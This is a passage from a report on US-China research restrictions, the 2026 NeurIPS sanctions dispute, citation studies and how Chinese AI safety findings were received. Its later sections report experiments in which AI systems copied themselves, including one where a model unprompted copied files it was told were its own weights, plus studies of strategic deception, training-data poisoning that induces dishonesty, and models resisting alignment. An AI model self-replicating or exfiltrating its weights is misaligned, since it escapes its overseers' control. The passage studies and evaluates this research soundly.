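The committee's evidence consists largely of published papers. In a September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, it counted about 1,400 papers published in the previous two years from Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research. The figures show that such partnerships were common but not how much China's military gained from them, since anyone could read the papers. A partner does, however, also pick up techniques and unpublished results. In its July 2026 statement welcoming the NSF policy, the committee added that universities had been warned for years and that most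 had not adopted a ban themselves.

Concealment is a separate and stronger complaint. A funder cannot weigh a conflict of interest that it does not know about, and Lieber's case shows that even eminent scientists have lied about Chinese money. This supports disclosure rules more than it supports bans on partnerships that researchers have already declared.

Universities accept some bans, and their associations mainly object to rules that are too broad. In a 2025 letter about the defence bill, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) welcomed basing a proposed prohibition on the Pentagon's existing list of institutions engaged in problematic activity. Universities regularly consult that list, and AAMC called its use consistent with current policy. According to Zhang, AAU and the Association of Public and Land-Grant Universities told Congress that the SAFE Research Act used "enormously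 broad definitions". They preferred the Pentagon's existing practice of assessing projects one by one, partly because joint work shows Americans where China is ahead. AAU also predicted an "unquestionable chilling effect" from the bill's disclosure rules, which would have covered conference attendance, personal travel and gifts of any value.

AAU's objection to the DETERRENT Act applies to friendly countries too. In *America Must Continue Leading the World in Science* (RealClearEducation, 2026), AAU argued that if an Israeli medical school reimbursed a professor for a trip to present a paper, the professor would have to disclose the reimbursement, and anti-Israel activists could use the disclosure to target the professor.

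Asian American scholars fear uneven enforcement. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, said that broad rules would fall mainly on Asian American researchers, "particularly of Chinese descent", whom others have long treated as "perpetual foreigners". In 2021, more than 150 Stanford professors made a similar complaint about the China Initiative to the attorney general. The number of defendants of Chinese heritage makes this fear understandable but does not prove bias, because prosecutors focused on China would probably charge many people of Chinese heritage even if they treated everyone fairly.

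The dispute is about whether a partner's institution is a good guide to a project's risk. It can be for work on missile guidance at a university that serves the Chinese military, but it is a poor guide for a joint test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, where both sides plan to publish everything. A rule based on a list of institutions applies equally to both projects unless someone obtains a waiver.

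### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

NeurIPS is an American foundation as well as a machine learning conference, and its handling of sanctions law extended a question about funding and trade to publication. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook for authors and reviewers, which stated that US sanctions forbade it to provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It therefore could not accept their papers.

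The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. Americans may have almost no dealings with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury often uses against terrorists and drug traffickers. The tool also covers a list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not trade. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on the website yage.ai, explains that Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on that investment list, which has nothing to do with academic services. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS appeared to exclude them.

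Reports disagreed about which institutions the rule covered and how many, which made it hard for authors to work out whether they could submit a paper. Wang Fei-Yue, a Chinese computer scientist, put the number at more than 800 Chinese entities in his commentary *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* ("This Collective Statement by Chinese Academia Has Far-Reaching Significance", 2026). The Wire China, an American magazine, referred to dozens, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is not a Treasury sanctions list, but some reports named them among the sanctioned institutions. An AI-generated summary on the Chinese news site Caixin wrongly placed Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list.

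Chinese organisations reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) urged Chinese computer scientists not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to the statement printed in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). Chinese universities use the list in promotion decisions, so removal could affect researchers' careers.

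On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, ended its funding for travel to NeurIPS and redirected the money to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights (*Statement*, 2026). Applicants for CAST projects could no longer present NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements. CAST said it would still accept the papers' influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated them fairly, so it had in effect rejected the American conference's endorsement but not the research. Some news reports nonetheless described the change as a refusal to recognise the papers at all.

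Some researchers outside China joined the protest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers. Others wanted the foundation to leave the United States.

NeurIPS backed down on 27 March, hours after CAST's statement. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised for linking to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow. The apology was still on its home page at the end of November (NeurIPS, 2026).

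The corrected rule is narrower but still strict. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars anyone on the SDN list and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with a listed party, but accepts people from institutions on the other lists. The correction also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, called the SDN-only rule a return to the conference's earlier policy. That policy already affected some researchers. Wang notes accusations that NeurIPS turned away accepted papers by Russian scholars in 2025 because of their affiliations.

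Even the narrower rule may go beyond the law. No court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, but that did not settle what a conference may do for someone on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

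### The lasting effects on NeurIPS

The boycott continued after the apology. The Wire China reported that CAST was still refusing to count the papers in April. A former NeurIPS area chair in China said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because others might consider it "politically incorrect" and hold it against them later. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. These accounts come from a few people, several of them anonymous, so they are not enough to determine how many papers NeurIPS lost.

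Submissions to another conference give some reason to doubt that the loss was large. Chinese authors sent more than 4,000 papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2026, over 60 per cent of the total, even though CCF had downgraded it from category A to B, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). However, some authors may have chosen IJCAI before they heard of the downgrade, and a lower rating is a milder signal than a call for a boycott.

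The conference still invites speakers from Chinese institutions. Tie-Yan Liu, head of Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk at the main NeurIPS venue in Sydney on 8 December 2026. Liu would be the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to do so, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase.

China had considerable leverage because NeurIPS needs Chinese papers and reviewers. Estimates of China's share of papers vary with the counting method. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers to mainland institutions, while an analysis cited by The Wire China found that China had overtaken the United States in 2025. NeurIPS also relied on more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers that year. Researchers from a smaller country under sanctions, such as Iran, could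 not have put the same pressure on the organisers.

### Huawei's reviewers at IEEE in 2019

Chinese scientists remembered a similar dispute with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional society and publisher. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE then told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. The China Computer Federation (CCF) protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two IEEE editorial boards.

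| | IEEE in 2019 | NeurIPS in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Huawei employees | People from any institution in the sanctions tool |
| What they could not do | Review or edit papers | Submit papers |
| Law behind the rule | Export controls | Treasury sanctions |
| Why it changed | The Commerce Department clarified the law | The foundation corrected its own reading |
| What remained | Huawei staff could review again | People linked to the SDN list still cannot submit |

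IEEE's restriction affected evaluation more directly because it limited who could review other people's work, though Huawei's researchers could still publish. NeurIPS excluded authors, so their papers would never have reached a reviewer. Neither organisation claimed that the excluded people did poor research.

The 2019 settlement was also more secure than NeurIPS's, because export-control law exempts published research and the government confirmed that Huawei staff could review papers. NeurIPS has no such assurance from OFAC, so its lawyers could become more cautious again if the Treasury enforced sanctions more aggressively.

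### Chinese restrictions on exchange

China's government has also made Chinese research harder for foreigners to access. In 2018 it told publicly funded researchers to give their data to their institutions before publishing in foreign journals. Its Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of data that officials consider important, and an expanded counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023. These laws rarely single out AI safety, but a cautious institute may hesitate to send test data or incident records abroad.

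Chinese restrictions have affected access to research as well as contact with researchers. From April 2023, CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off many foreign libraries from its dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Foreign specialists lost a source of Chinese students' writing on AI safety, however much they trusted those students.

Travel has become harder too. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. The following year, according to Reuters, China stopped two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

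Chinese state media criticise only the American restrictions. In July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* predicted that the NSF policy would exclude hundreds of Chinese companies and institutions from joint projects and discourage other American researchers from working with China. The prediction is plausible, but China's own travel advice and data rules would have some of the same effects.

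Visa decisions by other countries add a barrier that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. China had more registrations than any other country for the 2026 IJCAI meeting in Bremen, but far fewer Chinese researchers seemed to be there than had registered. Leiphone reported that one of the organisers attributed this largely to German visa refusals in Guangzhou.

### How rules about contact change what people read

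NeurIPS reviewers do not see authors' names, so they play no part in applying the sanctions rule, and an ineligible paper never reaches them. The author may publish it elsewhere, where fewer foreign researchers will come across it.

Funding rules work more indirectly. An American with an NSF grant may still read, cite and repeat a published safety test from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List. But replication often depends on details missing from the paper, such as the exact prompts or model settings. Asking the academy's researchers for these could count as collaboration if the replication is part of the funded project. Without these details, the American may have to report that a correct finding did not replicate.

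Fear also deters researchers from contact that the law allows. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

The 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a citation that Qiu and colleagues found among former co-authors suggests how much such lost contact could matter. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's former partners wrote 100 of the 1,000 American papers on its topic. If 8 per cent of the partners' papers and 3 per cent of the others cite the laboratory's work, it receives 35 citations. Had a rule prevented those partnerships, it would receive 30, about 14 per cent fewer, even though no reader thought less of the research. The true loss would probably be smaller, because co-authors often knew each other's work before they collaborated.

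## Studies of what political tension did to science

If suspicion reduces the use of foreign research, citations between two countries should fall when their relations suddenly worsen. Economists have looked for such declines after 2016, when relations between the United States and China deteriorated, and after 1914, when war split the world's leading scientists into two camps. They mostly use difference-in-differences, as in this invented example.

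Suppose Chinese papers gave 20 per cent of their references to American work before a dispute with the United States and 17 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the share going to British work fell from 5 to 4 per cent, although China had no dispute with Britain. Better research at home might explain the British decline, and would probably have reduced the American share too. The method therefore subtracts one change from the other:

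*effect of the dispute = (17 − 20) − (4 − 5) = −2 percentage points*

This is right only if the two shares would have changed by the same number of percentage points without the dispute. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the shares moved in parallel before the dispute. The result also depends on whether the changes are measured in points or per cent. The American share fell by 15 per cent of its earlier level and the British share by 20 per cent, so anyone comparing those figures would conclude that the dispute did no harm.

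### Who cited whom less after 2016

In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024, results revised May 2025), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues measured how often Chinese and American scientific papers cite each other. For 2.1 million papers published by teams in China between 2011 and 2019, they compared the share of references going to American work with the share going to British work. They needed a different comparison for American citations of Chinese work, because no other country's science had grown like China's. They therefore compared the share of references going to Chinese work in American papers with the share in British papers, using 2.8 million papers from the two countries.

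The table shows the changes from 2016 onwards, in percentage points, relative to the British comparison group. The last column covers only papers with at least one author whose name an algorithm classed as ethnically Chinese.

| References counted | Chinese papers citing American work | American papers citing Chinese work | American papers with an ethnically Chinese author citing Chinese work |
|---|---|---|---|
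| All | −1.38 | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| To work from the previous five years | −1.40 | +0.02 | −0.87 |
| To the most cited 1% of work | −1.42 | −0.01 | −0.44 |
| To recent work in the most cited 1% | −3.21 | −0.02 | −0.86 |

Only the changes in the first and last columns are statistically significant. The clearest fall was therefore in Chinese papers' use of American research. The share they gave to American work fell by 6.5 per cent of its normal level, and by 10 per cent for recent work.

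Chinese scientists' citations of American research fell most for recent, highly cited papers. Flynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the scientists lost touch with American research, rather than just becoming less willing to acknowledge it. Their estimates suggest that age mattered more than quality. Citations fell by about 4 per cent for highly cited work of any age, but by about 12 per cent for highly cited work that was also recent.

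Some of this decline may have nothing to do with politics. About 21 per cent of the references in Chinese papers were to American work and 4 per cent to British work. If better Chinese research had displaced 8 per cent of each, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3. The difference between those falls is 1.4 points, the whole estimated effect. The main evidence against this explanation is that the two shares moved in parallel before 2016, when Chinese science was also growing fast. Comparing percentage changes in the two shares would be a useful check. Until someone does this, the size of the political effect is less certain than the small standard errors suggest.

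On average, American teams did not cite Chinese work measurably less than they had before, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 9 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. It would also miss any new suspicion that British scientists shared. Bias could have been present even without a change, since an older gap like the one in chemistry could have persisted throughout.

The average also doesn't show that American teams with an ethnically Chinese member cited Chinese work less, by about a quarter of the usual share for such papers. These teams wrote nearly a quarter of the papers, so the overall average could stay flat only if other American teams cited Chinese work more, by roughly 0.2 points, or if the mix of teams changed.

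Flynn and colleagues suspect that ethnically Chinese scientists in America avoided citing Chinese work because they did not want to signal ties to China. Migration is another possible explanation. They also found that Chinese doctoral students increasingly went to Britain and other English-speaking countries instead of the United States. Recent arrivals probably know more about current Chinese research than people who left years ago. If Britain gained such people while America lost them, British teams would cite more Chinese work and American teams less, even if nobody was afraid to cite it.

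Under either explanation, Chinese findings are less likely to be taken up in the United States. Among American chemistry papers, only those with a Chinese-named author cited Chinese work about as often as other work. If these authors stop citing Chinese work or leave the country, their American colleagues have fewer ways to hear of it.

### The evidence for a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activities because they fear attracting suspicion. Flynn and colleagues use this idea to explain their citation results and several other changes among ethnically Chinese scientists. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes than other students, and those who graduated in America became 4 per cent less likely to stay for their first job. The fall in enrolment was larger among students from the best universities,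 who had more choice about where to go.

Established researchers were affected too. The economists matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States with 228,139 others who had similar publication records and careers. The ethnically Chinese group's output fell by 8 to 11 per cent relative to the other group's, depending on which journals the economists counted and how they weighted them. Its members were also 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing.

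Many of these scientists had no obvious reason to fear an investigation. Output fell by about 8 per cent even among those who had no Chinese co-authors, no Chinese grants, no previous addresses in China and no citations of Chinese research. It fell by about 5 per cent among those with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in America. Lost partnerships in China can't explain these declines. A shortage of Chinese doctoral students might explain part of them, since ethnically Chinese professors often supervise those students.

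In a 2021 survey by Lee and Li, cited by Flynn and colleagues, 51 per cent of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of non-Chinese scientists. In a 2023 survey by Xie and colleagues, 72 per cent of scientists of Chinese descent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country.

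Local politics seems to matter as well. Enrolment fell by 3.5 percentage points in Republican-leaning states but did not change significantly in Democratic-leaning ones. Chinese applications dropped by about a third relative to other applications at a university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not drop at one in a Democratic-leaning state. Students apply before they seek a visa, so visa refusals cannot directly explain the difference in applications. But only two universities supplied suitable figures, and they may differ in other ways.

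The argument from timing is weaker. Flynn and colleagues point out that the changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and new visa restrictions, so these policies cannot have started them. But most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied by about January, long before Donald Trump won the presidency, and the research in papers published that year was often finished even earlier. A political explanation therefore requires campaign rhetoric to have had an effect very quickly. Prosecutions of Chinese scientists had also begun before 2018, as Flynn and colleagues show in their appendix, so early fears may have been a response to government action.

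### What happened to scientists with partners in the other country

The NIH investigations began on 20 August 2018, when the agency's director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2015 to 2021. Of these, 35,140 had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. The other 78,086 had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. Because research takes time to publish, the team counted 2019 as the first year the investigations could have had an effect.

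The scientists with Chinese partners then published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group, and those papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations in total. The gap was already visible in 2019, before COVID-19, and was larger in fields with more NIH funding and more US-China collaboration, as one would expect if the investigations caused it.

By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed investigations of only 214 scientists. Even if all of them had belonged to the affected group and stopped publishing, that would not explain a 10 per cent fall in the group's citations. The decline was also similar at universities with and without publicly known cases. In interviews with 12 scientists, Jia and colleagues heard about lost NIH funding, reduced access to Chinese students and collaborators, and reluctance to begin new projects with China.

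The fall in citations could reflect less uptake as well as lower-quality research. The affected scientists wrote fewer papers with Chinese partners and more with only American ones. Chinese scientists cite their compatriots' work heavily, so an American who loses a Chinese co-author may also lose readers in China.

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones, leaving out anyone who had worked with both. They use "China Initiative" as shorthand for all the American restrictions of 2018, including the NIH investigations, because they cannot separate one from another.

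After 2018, the group with American partners received 6 per cent fewer citations and published about 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals than the comparison group. Its members found new co-authors elsewhere as often as before, but their co-authors were less accomplished on average. They kept many long-standing American partners but formed fewer new partnerships with Americans, so the number of people who know both countries' research may keep shrinking.

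Working with American scientists seems to have mattered more to Chinese scientists' output than reading American papers did. Flynn and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had mostly cited American work with similar researchers who had mostly cited British work. By 2019 the output of those who cited American work had not fallen significantly relative to that of the others, even when the economists gave more weight to papers in influential journals. A Chinese scientist can still download an American paper after relations worsen, but it is harder to replace a colleague who explains which results matter and which methods failed.

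The effect on China as a whole depends on how much of its research involved Americans. Aghion and colleagues estimate that lost collaborations reduced China's total papers by 4 per cent but its papers in leading journals by much more, leaving about 60,000 in 2021 instead of 72,000. They call the overall effect modest because China's output kept rising. The leading-journal estimate is a rough extrapolation, since it assumes that every lost joint paper did as much damage as those in their sample.

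### Changing the subject

Scientists can also avoid suspicion by changing research topics. Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such moves were by comparing 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries.

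They judged how far a scientist had moved by looking at the journals that each new paper cited:

*change of topic = 1 − similarity between the journals cited in the new paper and in the scientist's earlier papers*

The topic-change score is 0 if a paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. From 2019, scientists with Chinese partners changed topic more than the comparison group, and their annual US government funding fell by 17.5 per cent relative to that group. The data don't show whether they won fewer grants or applied for fewer.

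Scientists with Chinese partners lost less federal funding if they changed topic. Among scientists who changed topic the most, funding did not differ significantly between those with Chinese partners and those without. But changing topic did not protect early-career scientists, those of Asian descent or those in the fields that scientists were leaving fastest, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Scientists chose whether to change topic, and those who could do so easily may have been better at winning grants anyway.

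When researchers change topics, uptake can fall in a way that the usual comparisons miss. An American who stops working on a subject also stops reading and citing Chinese papers about it, but studies that match papers by topic, like the one in chemistry, would miss this loss. In AI safety, if a researcher who had followed Chinese work on dangerous model abilities moved to a less sensitive subject, that work would lose an informed reader, even if everyone still in the field treated it fairly.

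By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of other scientists. Li and colleagues found that those who stopped were concentrated in fields central to US-China competition, including engineering and computing.

### The First World War and the boycott of German science

The recent studies concern scientists who could still get one another's papers, which many could not do during the First World War. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used date stamps from Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

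Personal contact between scientists also fell sharply. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former partners until 1926. Organisers banned Germans from all international conferences in 1919 and from about half in 1925. The organisers of the 1921 and 1924 Solvay physics conferences invited only one German, Albert Einstein. He declined both times, the second time because they had not invited any of his German colleagues.

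Iaria and colleagues compared citations of recent work from the enemy camp with citations of recent work from the scientist's own country. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by about 85 per cent relative to the home share. Ignorance and hostility could both have caused this, so they also looked at citations of enemy research from before the war, which scientists already knew. These did not fall disproportionately. They conclude that scientists probably failed to cite the newer work because they did not know about it, not because they refused to.

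Allied chemists still cited older German chemistry even though German Nobel laureates had publicly defended the German army's killing of Belgian civilians. This is good evidence that political hatred need not stop scientists from using an enemy's findings once they know them. It doesn't prove that hostility had no effect, because a new paper is easier to leave out than a famous result that the whole field relies on.

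Scientists produced less when they lost access to leading research. Before the First World War, American biochemists had relied heavily on the best work from countries that became enemies, while American biologists had relied more on work from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of enemy research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

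AI researchers today face a milder version of this problem. A safety paper from Shanghai can reach London within minutes, so researchers are more likely to lose contact with colleagues who would tell them about the paper than to lose access to it.

### Applying these results to AI safety

Many things changed around 2016. Flynn and colleagues deliberately treat rhetoric, public opinion and policy as one bundle, so their estimates cannot show how much good a particular reform would do. China had also been recruiting scientists back from abroad since before 2016 and encouraging its researchers to rely less on other countries.

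Chinese science would have replaced some American work even without political tension. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier papers. The share of phrases traced to papers from China rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China led in AI by 2025. A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read a particular paper, but the long trend makes it risky to blame every lost citation of American work on politics.

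None of these studies reports citation results for AI separately, let alone for AI safety. Jia and colleagues cover the life sciences, where work often depends on expensive laboratories and government grants. AI safety researchers can do more with published papers and open-weight models, which may make them less dependent on official partnerships. But both governments consider AI strategically important, so its researchers may have more reason than most biologists to worry about suspicion.

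Most of the data are old by the standards of AI. They end in 2019 for Flynn and colleagues, in 2021 for Jia and colleagues and for Aghion and colleagues, and in 2023 for Li and colleagues. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, joint American and Chinese research on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and has since fallen, although the United States remains China's largest research partner. The fall in Chinese citations of American work may have grown since the period these studies cover, and the American average may no longer be flat.

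NSF's new ban on funding work with listed institutions could provide a clearer test than the events of 2016. Researchers could compare AI safety scientists who hold NSF grants with similar American scientists who have other funding, before and after the ban. If the NSF-funded scientists began to cite Chinese safety papers less, including papers by people they had never worked with, the rule would have affected more than the collaborations it forbids.

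## How particular Chinese and other non-Western safety findings were received

Averages over thousands of papers rarely show why a laboratory ignored one result and built on another. Tracing a single finding from publication to use can reveal a mechanism, such as a critic's reason for disbelief or a personal contact who may have passed the paper on, but not how common that mechanism is. A paper that everyone overlooked leaves no reviews or replies to trace, so well-documented cases probably make Chinese work look better received than it is.

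### Fudan University's claim about self-replication

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai et al., 2024). They tested systems built on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B from the American company Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from China's Alibaba. When told to replicate, the Llama system made a separate working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10. This contradicted two leading American developers, OpenAI and Google, which had given their own, more capable models the lowest rating for this risk.

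Ten trials are enough to show that a system can copy itself, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 per cent for the Llama system and from about 55 to almost 100 per cent for the Qwen system. The interpretation is less well supported than the result. Pan and colleagues warned that such systems might "form an AI species" beyond human control, but the systems they tested copied themselves because the researchers told them to. The comparison with OpenAI and Google is also uneven, because the Fudan systems could access their own weights, while the companies' models run on company servers. As Pan and colleagues point out, a copy of a system built on one of those models would stop working if the company switched off the server.

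AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025) named the country in its headline, but the doubt it raised was the lack of peer review. That objection also applies to the ratings that OpenAI and Google published for their own models. On internet forums about AI safety, critics replied that copying a working program is an ordinary programming task, and that computer viruses have replicated for decades. Some wanted a harder test, in which a system would also have to earn money and obtain its own computing power. These objections concern the method and the definition, and critics could have raised them about a Western paper. However, people seldom admit to doubting a result because of its country, so the stated reasons don't rule out that some critics trusted the finding less because it came from China.

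Other Chinese researchers also reached a less alarming conclusion. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory included the same two models in a larger assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed its red line for any risk. Only some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow warning zone for self-replication, and neither of the models Fudan tested is a reasoning model. The two groups probably set different thresholds. The Fudan trials counted a separate copy on the same machine, while the Shanghai definition concerns copies on other machines. Shanghai's red lines also mark outcomes that would be intolerable in practice, which depends on where people deploy a model and who might misuse it.

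The Fudan group repeated its tests on more systems. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, and again disputed American companies' ratings. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke of the two models tested. But the second study is not an independent reproduction, because the same group ran both and a flaw in its approach could affect both.

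The best evidence on whether Western researchers judged the work fairly comes from a review that applied one yardstick to 19 studies. For Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, three people independently rated each study on three points:

- whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure
- whether it covers the whole of that property
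- whether the result would carry over to real use

The reviewers called a study "speculative" if it failed seriously on any point, weak evidence if its marks were mostly cautionary, and strong evidence if they were mostly good. They rated the Chinese work from Fudan as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously. They gave the same rating to a study by the British government's AI Security Institute that reached the opposite conclusion. No study from any country, including the well-known Western demonstrations of deception by AI models, got a higher rating as evidence that a dangerous property was present.

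Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on discussions of AI safety, so their inclusion of the Fudan work suggests that Western specialists had noticed it. The Fudan group's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, quotes endorsements from the director of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and from professors in the United States and the Netherlands. Such a page naturally leaves out critics, so it doesn't show how much support the finding had overall.

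The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses self-replication without relying on the Fudan experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and illustrate this with the British institute's tests. Their example of laboratory copying is an experiment by Apollo Research, a London evaluator, in which a model copied files that the researchers had presented as its own weights.

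Apollo and the Fudan group published their experiments in the same month. The Fudan systems made real copies of themselves but were instructed to, whereas Apollo's model copied files without being told to, though the files were not really its weights. Unprompted copying is arguably more relevant to loss of control, so Bengio and colleagues had a good reason, unrelated to China, to choose Apollo's experiment. They did not explain the choice and could have cited both.

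### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models

The Shanghai assessment had a smoother reception, perhaps because it didn't contradict anyone. Its researchers tested 18 Chinese, American and French models in seven areas and placed each model in a green zone (suitable for routine use), a yellow zone (needing stronger safeguards) or a red zone (development or use should stop).

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
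| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

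Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, gave the study a long, favourable summary in his newsletter, Import AI. He called the assessment thorough and wrote that its findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". He raised no concern about the laboratory's links to the Chinese state. This is good evidence that a Chinese safety study could reach an influential American reader within weeks and gain his trust.

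The newsletter even stated the findings a little more confidently than the researchers had. It reported that AI systems now posed "non-trivial" risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai team had not assessed radiological or nuclear risks, and had said that stronger claims about biology and chemistry would need more detailed work.

Readers may have believed the Shanghai study more readily than the Fudan one because it agreed with what they already thought. This could be fair even if they trusted both groups equally. If a reader expects either group to be right 80 per cent of the time and gives a claim an even chance of being true, a study supporting it would raise that chance to 80 per cent. If the reader had given the claim only a 5 per cent chance, an equally good study would raise it to just 17 per cent. The difference in reception therefore does not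 show which group readers trusted more. It does suggest a practical problem, because the foreign findings most useful to a developer are those that contradict its own tests, and these are the hardest to believe.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a second *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updating five of the seven areas. They tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and added ways to reduce the risks. With one training method, a model's opinions shifted up to 62 per cent less under persuasion. They also found that mixing 1 to 5 per cent of flawed examples into a model's training data could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

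That last result extends work by researchers in Europe and the United States, who showed in early 2025 that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Liu and colleagues also rely on estimates by the American evaluator METR of how fast AI agents are improving. The Shanghai laboratory was building on Western safety research while both governments were restricting contact.

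A sceptic could fault the update regardless of its origin. The text lists Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the tested models, but none of them is in the table of models. The same sentence appears in the 2025 edition, so the researchers probably forgot to remove it. A reader who already distrusted the laboratory might take the slip as proof of carelessness, while a sympathetic reader might not notice it.

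### The Peking University paper on resisting alignment

Researchers at Peking University had more success with a theoretical idea. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then use much smaller datasets to make it helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are "elastic", meaning that a little further training tends to pull them back towards their behaviour after pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

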